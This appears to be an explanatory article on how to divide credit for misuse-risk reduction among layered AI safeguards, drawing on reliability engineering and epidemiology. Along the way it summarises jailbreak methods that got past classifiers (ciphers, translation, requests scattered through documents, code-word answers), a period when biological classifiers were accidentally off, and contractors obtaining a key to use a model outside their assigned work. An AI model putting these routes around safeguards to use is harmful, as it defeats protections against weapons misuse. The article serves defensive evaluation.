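# Dividing Credit for Risk Reduction Among Layered AI Safeguards

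## What a safeguard stack is and what there is to divide

AI developers protect their strongest language models against misuse with several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to block dangerous exchanges, and limit who may use the most sensitive abilities. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers around one model form a stack. The stack removes some amount of risk, and dividing credit means saying how much of it each layer removed. Game theorists, epidemiologists and reliability engineers worked on versions of this problem long before AI developers did, and most of the methods come from them.

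Layering is common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a range of controls that its members use or are researching, and the known limitations of those controls. Some are inside the model and others are in the system around it. This approach is usually called defense in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, applies the term to the whole life of a model, from research through internal use to public release.

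### The layers of a current stack

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such stack in detail. The card is the safety report for three models released in July, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company carried most of the design over to Astra, a stronger model, in September. Astra is the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The reasoning behind the stack is that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a later barrier can stop an attacker who has got past an earlier one.

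Suppose a user with no special clearance asks for help with a dangerous experiment on a respiratory virus. The first safeguard is the model's safety training. OpenAI trains its models not to produce biological, chemical or cybersecurity content that breaks its policies, and in biology it keeps this training separate from that of the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. On test prompts about severe biological harm, without counting any other layer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safe responses and Astra 99.8%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused 59% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals, and Astra refused 91.5%. These test sets lean towards difficult cases, so the percentages don't measure the share of real misuse that training stops.

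If the model starts to comply, activation classifiers may interrupt it. They scan the model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it produces each word, for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they detect one, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI introduced these classifiers for Sol and Terra, but not for Luna.

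A two-tier monitor also scans every exchange. A fast classifier passes any conversation that touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy. The slower model identifies which kind of threat, if any, the answer falls under and blocks high-risk answers. The monitor is stricter than the monitored model's own training because it also blocks some dual-use help, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. On a difficult evaluation set, the two tiers together flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples.

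Some misuse is visible only over time. A user might spread a project over many conversations that each look harmless, so OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, OpenAI expanded the context available to the monitors when they examine high-risk accounts.

OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and in certain cases to human reviewers, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. Enforcement probably does little about the exchange that triggered it, but it can prevent later attempts. Those matter because OpenAI expects that a would-be attacker in biology would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. A test that sends single prompts to a model will not measure this effect.

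Finally, trust-based access makes the rules depend on who the user is. Vetted biology organisations and verified security professionals can apply for a more permissive configuration, while everyone else gets the stricter one. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders.

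That makes six layers, but the count is partly a matter of choice. The fast topical classifier only decides what the slower model will examine and blocks nothing itself, so it would be odd to list it separately. The activation classifiers also send worrying conversations to the slower model, so two of the six layers share a part. OpenAI's September summary lists only three layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Assigning a figure to each layer requires first deciding where one ends and the next begins.

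Dividing credit also requires settling which risk is at issue. With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model, such as moving sensitive data that the user never asked it to touch. For the next release, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes strengthened protections against unauthorised distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's outputs. Neither safeguard is aimed mainly at the virus experiment. Credit for reducing misuse therefore has to come from a table about misuse, and the same stack would need another table for another risk.

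### Who asks for per-layer figures

Developers have to decide which safeguards to keep. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Safeguards cost money and get in users' way, so keeping all of them is not automatically the right choice. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs on all of Astra's tool-using work outside the company, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists it among the measures that come "with significant compute cost". OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, with legitimate security work sometimes slowed or stopped. A test by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from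 AI, gives an idea of the tradeoff. SecureBio ran harmful and harmless biology requests through the safeguarded versions of two models. In the results OpenAI published, Astra's version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. A developer with those results would want to know which layers caused each change.

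A regulator deciding whether to require one more safeguard needs to know how much it would reduce risk, given the safeguards already in place, and whether that reduction is worth the added cost. Inside a company, safety teams compete for staff and computing power, and a team that can quantify the risk its layer removed can use that figure to argue for its budget. Budget holders will want the teams' figures to be shares of one total, because otherwise two teams can claim the same reduction. The regulator doesn't need shares of a total, so a single number per layer may not serve both the regulator and the company.

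### Configurations and residual risk

Some notation makes the problem exact. A configuration, S, is a particular subset of the layers switched on, with all the others off. The residual risk R(S) is the expected harm that remains in that configuration: the harm of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up. The risk removed is the difference from having no safeguards at all,

v(S) = R(no layers) − R(S).

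When S is the full stack, v(S) is the quantity to divide.

Each layer can be on or off, so a stack of n layers has 2^n configurations. Describing the stack fully takes a table that lists the residual risk of each configuration, which means 8 entries for three layers and 64 for six.

Nobody fills in such a table completely for a real stack of any size, because each entry requires separate testing on a version of the model that the developer may never release. Small parts of such tables have been published. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) examines several versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. One test asks the model for help evading the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. If we treat safety training and biological classifiers as the two layers, the refusal rates on this test fill three of the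 table's four entries.

| Safety training | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0% |
| On | Off | 2.1% at first, 100% after an update |
| Off | On | No figure |
| On | On | 100% |

The update came after SecureBio told OpenAI how rarely the early version refused. Even complete figures would give only refusal rates, which are a proxy for R(S). In some cases where the early version did not refuse, it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio judged that the swap can reduce the direct risk but that the help might still apply to a dangerous sequence. Such answers may remove some of the harm, but in the refusal rate they count the same as answers that remove none.

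OpenAI published more partial data in its July report. The company ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without redesign, and tested one it found on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks. An early version of the safeguards cut that to 10.0%, and further work brought it to 0%. These figures cannot be combined with SecureBio's in one table because they cover a different model and a different harm, and they hold for one particular attack. A usable table needs every entry to be in the same unit and measured against the same threat.

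### What the figures should do

Dividing credit means turning the table of 2^n residual risks into n numbers, one for each layer. People who ask for these numbers usually expect them to sum to the total risk that the stack removed. They also expect each number to equal a change in risk that would occur if someone switched that layer on or off.

A simple way to make each layer's number match a real change is to use its first-in figure, the risk the layer removes when it is the only one present. In the notation above, this is v(S) where S contains only that layer. A worked example shows what happens when these figures are added together.

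### A three-layer example

A hypothetical stack has three layers: safety training (T), classifiers (C) and access controls (A). With no safeguards, the risk is 100 units, such as 100 attempted misuses that would each do one unit of harm. Training lets through 40% of the attempts that reach it, classifiers let through 20%, and access controls let through 50%. The example assumes that the layers fail independently, so getting past one doesn't change an attempt's chance of getting past the others, although real layers can miss the same inputs. The numbers are invented so that the risk is known for every combination of layers and every method of dividing credit can be tried on the example.

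Because the failures are independent, the residual risk of any configuration is 100 multiplied by the pass rates of the layers that are on. With only training and classifiers on, the residual risk is 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8.

| Layers on | Residual risk R(S) | Risk removed v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| T | 40 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 80 |
| A | 50 | 50 |
| T, C | 8 | 92 |
| T, A | 20 | 80 |
| C, A | 10 | 90 |
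| T, C, A | 4 | 96 |

The full stack removes 96 of the original 100 units of risk, and credit for those 96 units has to be divided among the safeguards. The first-in figures are 60 for training, 80 for classifiers and 50 for access controls. They add up to 190, almost twice the risk that the stack removes and more than the original total.

Independent layers can still catch many of the same attempts. Independence means only that they do so no more and no less often than chance would produce. Training would stop 60 of the 100 attempts by itself, and classifiers, which stop 80% of whatever reaches them, would have stopped 48 of those 60. The two first-in figures add up to 140 because they count these 48 attempts twice. The pair removes only 92, since no layer can remove harm that another layer has already removed.

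The same count works for all three layers. Of the 100 attempts, 4 get past every layer, 26 can be stopped by only one layer, 46 by exactly two, and 24 by any of the three. First-in figures count each attempt once for every layer that could have stopped it, so they add up to 26 + (2 × 46) + (3 × 24) = 190.

The figures can be scaled to sum to 96, but they then no longer match any change in risk. Multiplying each by 96/190 gives about 30.3 for training, 40.4 for classifiers and 25.3 for access controls. Adding access controls, for example, lowers the risk in the table by 50, 20, 10 or 4 units, depending on which other layers are already on.

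## Taking one layer away from the full stack

Of the four figures for access controls, only the 4 matters to a developer that already runs all three layers and is thinking of dropping that one. It is the leave-one-out figure: the rise in residual risk when one layer comes out of the full stack and everything else stays on. For layer i it is

v(all) − v(all but i),

which is the same as R(all but i) − R(all).

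The table in the last section gives the figures for all three layers. Without training, the other two layers leave 10 units of risk instead of 4, so training scores 6. Without classifiers, the residual risk is 20, so classifiers score 16. Without access controls, it is 8, so access controls score 4. The three scores add up to 26, although the full stack removes 96 units.

The other 70 units are attempts that two or three layers could each have stopped. If one layer is removed, another still catches them, so they appear in no layer's leave-one-out figure. First-in figures, by contrast, count them more than once.

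The leave-one-out figure measures what a developer would lose by dropping a layer today, but it is a poor guide to how much each layer contributed to the 96 units the stack removes. The figure for access controls is only 4, though they would stop half of all attempts on their own. A layer's figure also changes when another layer does. If the developer improves the classifiers so that they let through 10% of attempts instead of 20%, training's figure falls from 6 to 3, even though the training hasn't changed. If budgets followed these figures, a safety team would lose money whenever another team improved its layer.

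### Layers that overlap or depend on each other

The example so far assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that the classifiers catch everything training catches, and more. Adding training to the classifiers then makes no difference. The classifiers leave 20 units with or without training, and the full stack leaves 10, the same as classifiers and access controls without training. The other rows of the table don't change.

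This stack removes 90 units of risk. Training now scores 0, because the residual risk is 10 with or without it. Classifiers and access controls each score 10, because dropping either one raises the residual risk from 10 to 20.

Zero is the right answer for a developer that will certainly keep the other two layers running. But training still removes 60 units by itself, and it acts as a backup whenever the classifiers are down. With the classifiers off and access controls on, training cuts the risk from 50 to 20. If a classifier outage affected 5% of traffic at random, training would therefore reduce risk by 1.5 units on average. A table where every layer is fully on or fully off leaves out this reduction.

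The more serious mistake is to add up several leave-one-out figures of zero and conclude that all those layers can be removed without loss. Suppose the developer of the independent stack adds a second copy of the classifiers, which blocks exactly the same attempts as the original. The stack still leaves 4 units of risk. Dropping either copy changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out figure of zero. Dropping both raises the residual risk to 20, a loss of 16. Each copy's figure is zero only while the other is in place, and it rises to 16 once the other is removed. A developer that wants to remove several layers has to recalculate after each removal or calculate the loss for the whole group at once.

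When one layer depends on another, the figures can add up to more than the stack removes. In a separate stack with classifiers and account bans, the company bans users only when a classifier flags them. Classifiers alone remove 60 of 100 units of risk. Bans alone remove nothing, because nobody is ever flagged. Together they remove 90. Taking away the classifiers loses all 90 units, since the bans stop working too, while taking away the bans loses 30. These losses add up to 120 rather than 90 because the 30 units that need both layers are counted twice.

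| Stack | Leave-one-out figures | Sum | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | T 6, C 16, A 4 | 26 | 96 |
| Redundant | T 0, C 10, A 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Complementary | C 90, B 30 | 120 | 90 |

The sum can therefore be smaller or larger than the total. A shortfall suggests overlap and an excess suggests dependence, but a real stack can have both, and they may partly cancel. Rescaling the figures to fit the total would hide any shortfall or excess. In the complementary stack, it would give classifiers 67.5 and bans 22.5. Averaging over orders, which a later section covers, gives different shares again.

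### Importance measures in reliability engineering

Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries faced the same difficulty. Since the late 1960s, researchers have developed importance measures, which express how much one component contributes to the risk that a system fails. *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, a survey by Karanta from the Finnish research centre VTT, gives formulas for the common ones.

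They carry over to safeguards if a system failure means that a misuse attempt gets past every layer, and a component failure means that one layer misses the attempt. Let F be the current probability of system failure, F(i fails) the probability if layer i missed everything, and F(i works) the probability if layer i stopped everything. In the independent example, F is 0.04. It would be 0.10 if training missed everything and zero if training stopped everything.

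| Measure | Formula | T | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | F(i fails) − F(i works) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Risk achievement worth | F(i fails) / F | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Risk reduction worth | F / F(i works) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Probability that a minimal cut set containing i has failed, given that the system has failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Risk achievement worth is the leave-one-out comparison written as a ratio. Dropping the classifiers would multiply the residual risk by five. The difference, F(i fails) − F, is called risk achievement, and for 100 attempts it gives the same 6, 16 and 4 as before. It suits decisions about components that are temporarily out of action. Karanta lists allowed repair times among the uses of importance measures, and a component under repair is in effect a layer taken out of the stack.

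Birnbaum importance measures how strongly the system responds to a change in one layer. It compares the system when that layer is useless with the system when it is perfect, so it doesn't depend on how good the layer currently is. When failures are independent, multiplying it by the share of attempts that the layer stops gives the leave-one-out figure, which for training is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The other two measures concern the risk that remains. A minimal cut set is a smallest group of components whose joint failure brings the system down. The example has only one, made up of all three layers, because harm occurs only when all three miss. Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore 1 for every layer. Risk reduction worth is infinite for every layer, since a perfect version of any of them would stop the four remaining attempts. A developer can use these measures to see where improvements could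 cut the remaining risk, but they can't rank the layers in this example.

Systems with several routes to failure give more varied results. Karanta uses invented probabilities to analyse how a space reactor's control system could fail to shut the reactor down when the fuel gets too hot. Seven combinations of conditions lead to this failure. The Fussell-Vesely figures are 1 for the fuel temperature, 0.915 for the temperature sensor, 0.052 for the motor that drives the control rods and 0.034 for the position of the rods. They add up to about 2 because each combination consists of two conditions, so nearly every failure counts twice. The ranking depends on the measure. Fuel temperature comes first on Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth, but the sensor comes first on Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth.

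Engineers can usually accept figures that don't add up to the total, because they use them to rank components rather than to divide the total. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, slides from Finland's nuclear safety regulator, describe choosing the ranking criterion to fit the decision, such as where to direct maintenance and inspections. Analysts sometimes pair two measures, such as risk achievement worth, which shows how much the risk would rise if a component failed, and Fussell-Vesely importance, which shows how much of the existing risk involves that component.

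When a decision affects several components, adding their separate scores can mislead for the same reason as adding the zeros for the duplicate classifiers. Calculating one score for the whole group avoids this. Karanta's group version of Fussell-Vesely importance counts each combination that contains any member of the group once, even if it contains two. Borgonovo (2007) discusses how to compute these measures for groups as well as single events.

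Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, went further and proposed a measure that does add up. Their differential importance measure starts from a small change in every component's failure probability and gives each component its fraction of the resulting change in system risk. If pᵢ is the probability that layer i misses an attempt, and dpᵢ is a small change in it, the measure is

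DIMᵢ = (∂F/∂pᵢ × dpᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂F/∂pⱼ × dpⱼ).

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the shares add up to 1, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares.

If every layer's miss rate in the example rises by the same small amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, classifiers account for 52.6% of the added risk, training for 26.3% and access controls for 21.1%. If every miss rate instead rises by the same small percentage of its current value, each layer accounts for a third. The shares therefore depend on a decision about which kind of change is relevant.

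Applying these percentages to the 96 units would also be wrong, because they divide up the effect of slightly worsening the present stack, with every layer still there and working almost as well as before. They aren't shares of the risk that the stack has removed, even though they sum to 100%. This isn't a problem for an engineer weighing small changes to many components, but a company that wants to divide up the full reduction needs a different method.

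### A leave-one-out result for classifiers

The best-known published figure of this kind for an AI safeguard comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a pair of classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

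Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* tested its classifiers with jailbreak attempts built around ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts combined known tricks with methods such as ciphers and translation. The main results come from 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Language models graded the answers against a list of the details that an unrestricted model would give. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

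Claude kept its safety training in both conditions, so the difference of 81.6 percentage points is the leave-one-out figure for the classifiers. It applies to a stack of training and classifiers, tested on this set of attacks. The figure is easy to misread because Anthropic calls the comparison model "unguarded", though it lacked only the classifiers.

Such a figure helps a developer decide whether to keep the classifiers, because their drawbacks are also measured against a stack without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A developer can weigh these drawbacks directly against the drop in successful attacks, although this attack set, like OpenAI's test sets, leans towards difficult cases.

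A matching figure for training would require a model with classifiers but no safety training. Sharma and colleagues did not include one in this comparison, but their method allows a rough estimate of the effect of training alone. They discarded attempts that failed against a helpful-only model, one trained to assist with any request. Without either layer, the success rate should therefore be close to 100%, and training alone stopped about 14 of every 100 attempts.

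If the two layers act as separate filters, dropping training lets through between none and all of the 14 attempts that training stops, and the published numbers are not enough to narrow that range. If the layers also fail independently, the classifiers miss about 5% of those 14 attempts, the same rate as for the other 86 (4.4 out of 86), so training's leave-one-out figure is only about 0.7 points. It is also hard to say what "no training" should mean for a real model, which a later section discusses.

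The same paper reports another comparison, described as an evaluation of how each defensive component contributes. It used a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier prototype. The attack success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model, about 14% for the safety-trained model, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The helpful-only rate is low, probably because attackers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards. Removing the answer classifier from the full stack raises the rate by 1.5 points, and removing both classifiers raises it by 13.5 points. The leave-one-out figure for training can't be calculated, because every configuration with a classifier also used the safety-trained model.

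Anthropic does not appear to have published the missing figure since. The closest statement is in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two classifier systems that guarded different Claude models. They argued that the difference in models mattered little because the 2025 results had shown classifier robustness to be "the primary determinant of overall system robustness". Their assumption is reasonable when both models have had safety training. But the 2025 results do not show how the classifiers would perform around a model without safety training, so they can't support the stronger conclusion that this training adds little.

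Anthropic has also replaced the system behind the 4.4% result. Further testing had found attacks that scattered a harmful request through a harmless-looking document, or had the model answer in code words that looked innocent unless read with the question. The new classifiers read questions and answers together, and Anthropic estimates that they add roughly 1% to computing costs. The 81.6-point figure applies only to the old layer, so a developer deciding about the current one would need a new test.

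### An accidental removal

Controlled tests of this kind use prepared attacks. In principle, switching a safeguard off in normal use could show what it prevents among real users, and Anthropic once did this by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the episode, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

Anthropic deployed its first models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these workers, but Anthropic judged that many vendors could not have screened out the kind of attacker it was worried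 about.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It disabled both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. In terms of the complementary example, the setting removed the classifiers and any follow-up that depended on their flags. Even a perfect measurement of the harm would have shown the combined effect of those safeguards, not the effect of blocking alone.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched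 on dual-use topics. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The evidence is much too weak to conclude that the leave-one-out figure for biological classifiers is close to zero, even leaving aside the other safeguards that were down at the same time. The contractors were paid to do assigned tasks, and they may have differed from the public in how many wanted to do harm and how freely they would have tried. Because logs were missing, reviewers had to reconstruct events from raw transcripts, in some cases long afterward. They relied on a single model to identify the dangerous conversations, and staff read only a small number themselves.

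The biggest obstacle is that the harm is rare. Suppose, generously, that the contractors were a fair sample of all users and that the review would have caught every serious attempt. By a standard statistical rule, finding no cases among n people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. For 50,000 people, that is 6 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would have 6,000 people who would make a serious attempt, and the review would still have had about a 5% chance of finding nobody. With 2,000 such people, that chance would have been about 37%. The 133 million messages are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 50,000 people and so were not independent chances to observe an attacker.

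Residual risk is expected harm, so it also depends on how bad the outcome would be. An event with a one in a thousand chance of happening in those eleven months would almost certainly not have happened, but if that event were a pandemic, it could account for most of the expected harm. Anthropic said the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely and, rather than treating the quiet period as proof that the classifiers were unnecessary, raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

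Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifiers on it rather than a jailbreak that fooled them. Any laboratory figure is therefore a limited measure of a deployed safeguard, since the drop from 86% to 4.4% applies only to exchanges that the classifiers check.

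In a related incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was running without blocking classifiers for biology. The access controls therefore failed when the classifiers were already absent. A leave-one-out figure for either layer doesn't cover this case, because it measures the effect of removing that layer while the other is working.

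## Adding layers one at a time, and why the order matters

A company that wants shares of the 96 units can start from the unprotected model and add one layer after another. A layer's incremental credit is the risk it removes when it joins a stated set of other layers. For layer i joining the set S, it is

v(S with i) − v(S),

which is the same as R(S) − R(S with i).

Suppose the developer adds training first, then classifiers, then access controls. Training lowers the residual risk from 100 to 40, so its credit is 60. Classifiers lower it from 40 to 8, for a credit of 32, and access controls lower it from 8 to 4, for a credit of 4. Each step begins at the residual risk where the previous one ended, so the values in between cancel out:

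(100 − 40) + (40 − 8) + (8 − 4) = 100 − 4 = 96.

The same cancellation happens for any stack and any order, even if the layers overlap or depend on each other. Incremental credits therefore add up to the risk that the stack removes. Each credit also equals the change in risk from adding that layer at that point. In this example, neither first-in nor leave-one-out figures have both properties.

The difficulty is that three layers can go in six different orders, and each order gives a different division.

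| Order of adding | Training | Classifiers | Access controls | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, C, A | 60 | 32 | 4 | 96 |
| T, A, C | 60 | 20 less 4, or 16 | 20 | 96 |
| C, T, A | 12 | 80 | 4 | 96 |
| C, A, T | 6 | 80 | 10 | 96 |
| A, T, C | 30 | 16 | 50 | 96 |
| A, C, T | 6 | 40 | 50 | 96 |

In the order T, A, C, for example, training and access controls leave 20 units of risk and classifiers lower that to 4, so the classifiers get credit for 16 units.

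Training's credit ranges from 6 to 60, although the layers and the attackers are the same in every row. Classifiers range from 16 to 80 and access controls from 4 to 50. Each layer gets the most credit when added first (its first-in figure) and the least when added last (its leave-one-out figure). The order can also change the ranking. Classifiers reduce risk the most on their own, and risk would rise the most without them, but in the order T, A, C they get less credit than access controls.

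When layers depend on each other, a layer can get more credit if it is added later. In the stack with classifiers and account bans, the bans get 30 if they are added after the classifiers and 0 if they are added before them. The classifiers get 60 if they are added first and 90 if they are added second.

### When every order agrees

Training gets credit for 60 attempts if it is added first and classifiers second, and for 12 if those two are swapped. The difference is the 48 attempts that either layer could have stopped, because whichever layer is added first gets credit for all of them.

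Each layer gets the same credit in every order exactly when v is additive, meaning that each layer has a fixed number and the risk removed by any configuration is the sum of its layers' numbers. To see why, suppose each layer i gets the same credit, cᵢ, in every order. For any configuration S, choose an order that begins with the layers in S. Their credits add up to v(S), so v(S) is the sum of their cᵢ. Conversely, if v(S) is always such a sum, adding layer i raises it by cᵢ whichever other layers are present.

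Few stacks will meet this condition, because layers meant to back each other up will usually overlap. If two layers fail independently and stop shares s and t of all attempts, their overlap is 100 × s × t, which is zero only if one layer stops nothing. Two filters could be additive if one handled only biology requests and the other only cybersecurity requests.

### A test with synthetic targets

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to measure which defences stop which attacks on AI applications. An automated scanner sent 17 attack templates to four small programs that stood in for such applications but contained no language model. The first had no defences, and the second had only a refusal filter, which rejects prompts that match one of eight text patterns. The third had only budget controls: a cap on answer length, a list of permitted models and a limit of five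 requests a second. The fourth had the filter, the budget controls, authentication for tools, and a scrubber for credentials and personal data.

Maiorano counted findings, meaning pieces of evidence that an attack had worked. One template can produce several.

| Type of attack | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
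| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of exposed tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The refusal filter gets credit for 15 findings if it is added first. If it is added after budget controls, its credit should be 0, because budget controls alone leave only the six findings about exposed tools, and the filter did nothing about those when it ran alone. Budget controls get credit for 34 findings if they are added first and 19 if they are added after the filter. The remaining defences, added last in both orders, get credit for 6.

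Budget controls cannot recognise jailbreaks, but they stopped them here because the scanner sent everything from one address in quick succession. Once it exceeded the rate limit, the server rejected whatever came next, including single prompts unrelated to heavy use. Maiorano had expected those prompts to get through. The paper's summary still credits the refusal filter with stopping jailbreaks and prompt leaks, as if the filter had been added first.

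A slower attacker would change the result. In a separate test, Maiorano sent 60 prompts below the rate limit. The refusal filter blocked 10% of them, budget controls blocked none, and the full stack blocked 10%. None of the other defences acted on these prompts, so the filter's credit was 10 percentage points wherever it came in the order. When a language model reworded the prompts, the filter blocked only 2%.

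The zero for the refusal filter is an inference, because Maiorano never ran the filter and budget controls together without the other defences. If authentication and scrubbing are counted separately, the stack has four layers and 16 possible configurations, and the experiment covered four of them. Maiorano notes that measuring how the defences interact would require testing every combination. The experiment also counted all findings equally, and real applications would behave less predictably than these programs, which gave identical counts in all ten runs. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to what a refusal filter is worth in a real product. They do show that the defences overlap, so a company that lifted its rate limit for heavy users could expose those users to attacks that the limit had been stopping by accident.

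### Return on security controls

Some published comparisons measure each layer as if it were the first one added. To help companies decide which controls are worth buying, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, built a question-answering service around a small DeepSeek model and gave it access to 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, an automated testing tool, and estimated the probability that each of five kinds of attack would succeed. They then ran simulations that combined these probabilities with loss estimates based on a data breach report, and found an expected loss of $313,712 without any controls.

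The researchers defined return on control as

(expected loss at baseline − expected loss with the control) / cost of the control.

They assumed that each control cost $30,000, so the returns differ only because the losses do.

| Control | Expected loss | Reduction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control on documents | $18,966 | $294,746 | 9.83 |
| Redaction of personal data | $134,425 | $179,287 | 5.97 |
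| NeMo Guardrails, an output filter | $312,256 | $1,456 | 0.05 |

All three reductions were measured against the undefended service, so they are first-in figures in dollars. They add up to $475,489, about 50% more than the total expected loss.

Moulton and colleagues did not test any combination of controls, but their results put an upper limit on what a second control could add. Once access control is in place, only $18,966 of expected loss remains. Redaction could save no more than that, so its return would be at most 0.63, compared with 5.97 when used alone. The true figure is probably close to zero, because the researchers modelled access control by making the personal data unavailable, which would leave nothing to redact. If redaction came first, access control would still save at least $115,459, assuming that the two controls together do no worse than access control alone. A company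 could reasonably use the published returns to choose its first control, but it would need to recalculate them before choosing another.

### How epidemiologists order risk factors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. Their basic measure is the population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not occur if a risk factor were absent. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) illustrates it with an imaginary Ireland where nobody smokes but almost everything else is the same. If that country had 12% fewer cases of heart failure than the real one, the fraction for smoking would be 12%.

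In 1995, Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential attributable fractions, which divide the effect of removing several risk factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define the fraction for factor j, after the removal of the factors in S, as

[P(disease without S) − P(disease without S or j)] / P(disease now).

This is incremental credit, expressed as a share of the current risk, for removing a risk factor instead of adding a safeguard. The fractions add up to the same total in every order. *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (Eide, 2008) gives an example from an Italian study of breast cancer. Raising everyone's beta-carotene intake to a set level might have prevented 15.0% of cases, and raising vitamin E intake as well would have brought the figure to 21.5%. Vitamin E therefore gets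 credit for 6.5% of cases when it comes second.

According to Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the factor that has the largest attributable fraction on its own. In one study of chronic cough, smoking alone accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%, so smoking gets 41.2% and dust gets 10.0%. This order suits a health agency that plans to address the biggest cause first, but where causes overlap, it gives the biggest cause its highest possible share. For the safeguards, the same rule produces the order C, T, A, with 80 units for classifiers, 12 for training and 4 for access controls.

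Mason and Tu follow the order of cause and effect instead. Smoking during pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, which raises the risk of intellectual disability. They count smoking first and include the harm it does through birth weight. Birth weight then gets only the part of its effect that smoking doesn't explain. In one of their invented datasets, the earlier factor gets 26.67% and the later one 18.33%, for a total of 45%. If the factors interact, they report the interaction separately. They criticise Eide and Gefeller for giving everything that remains to the later factor.

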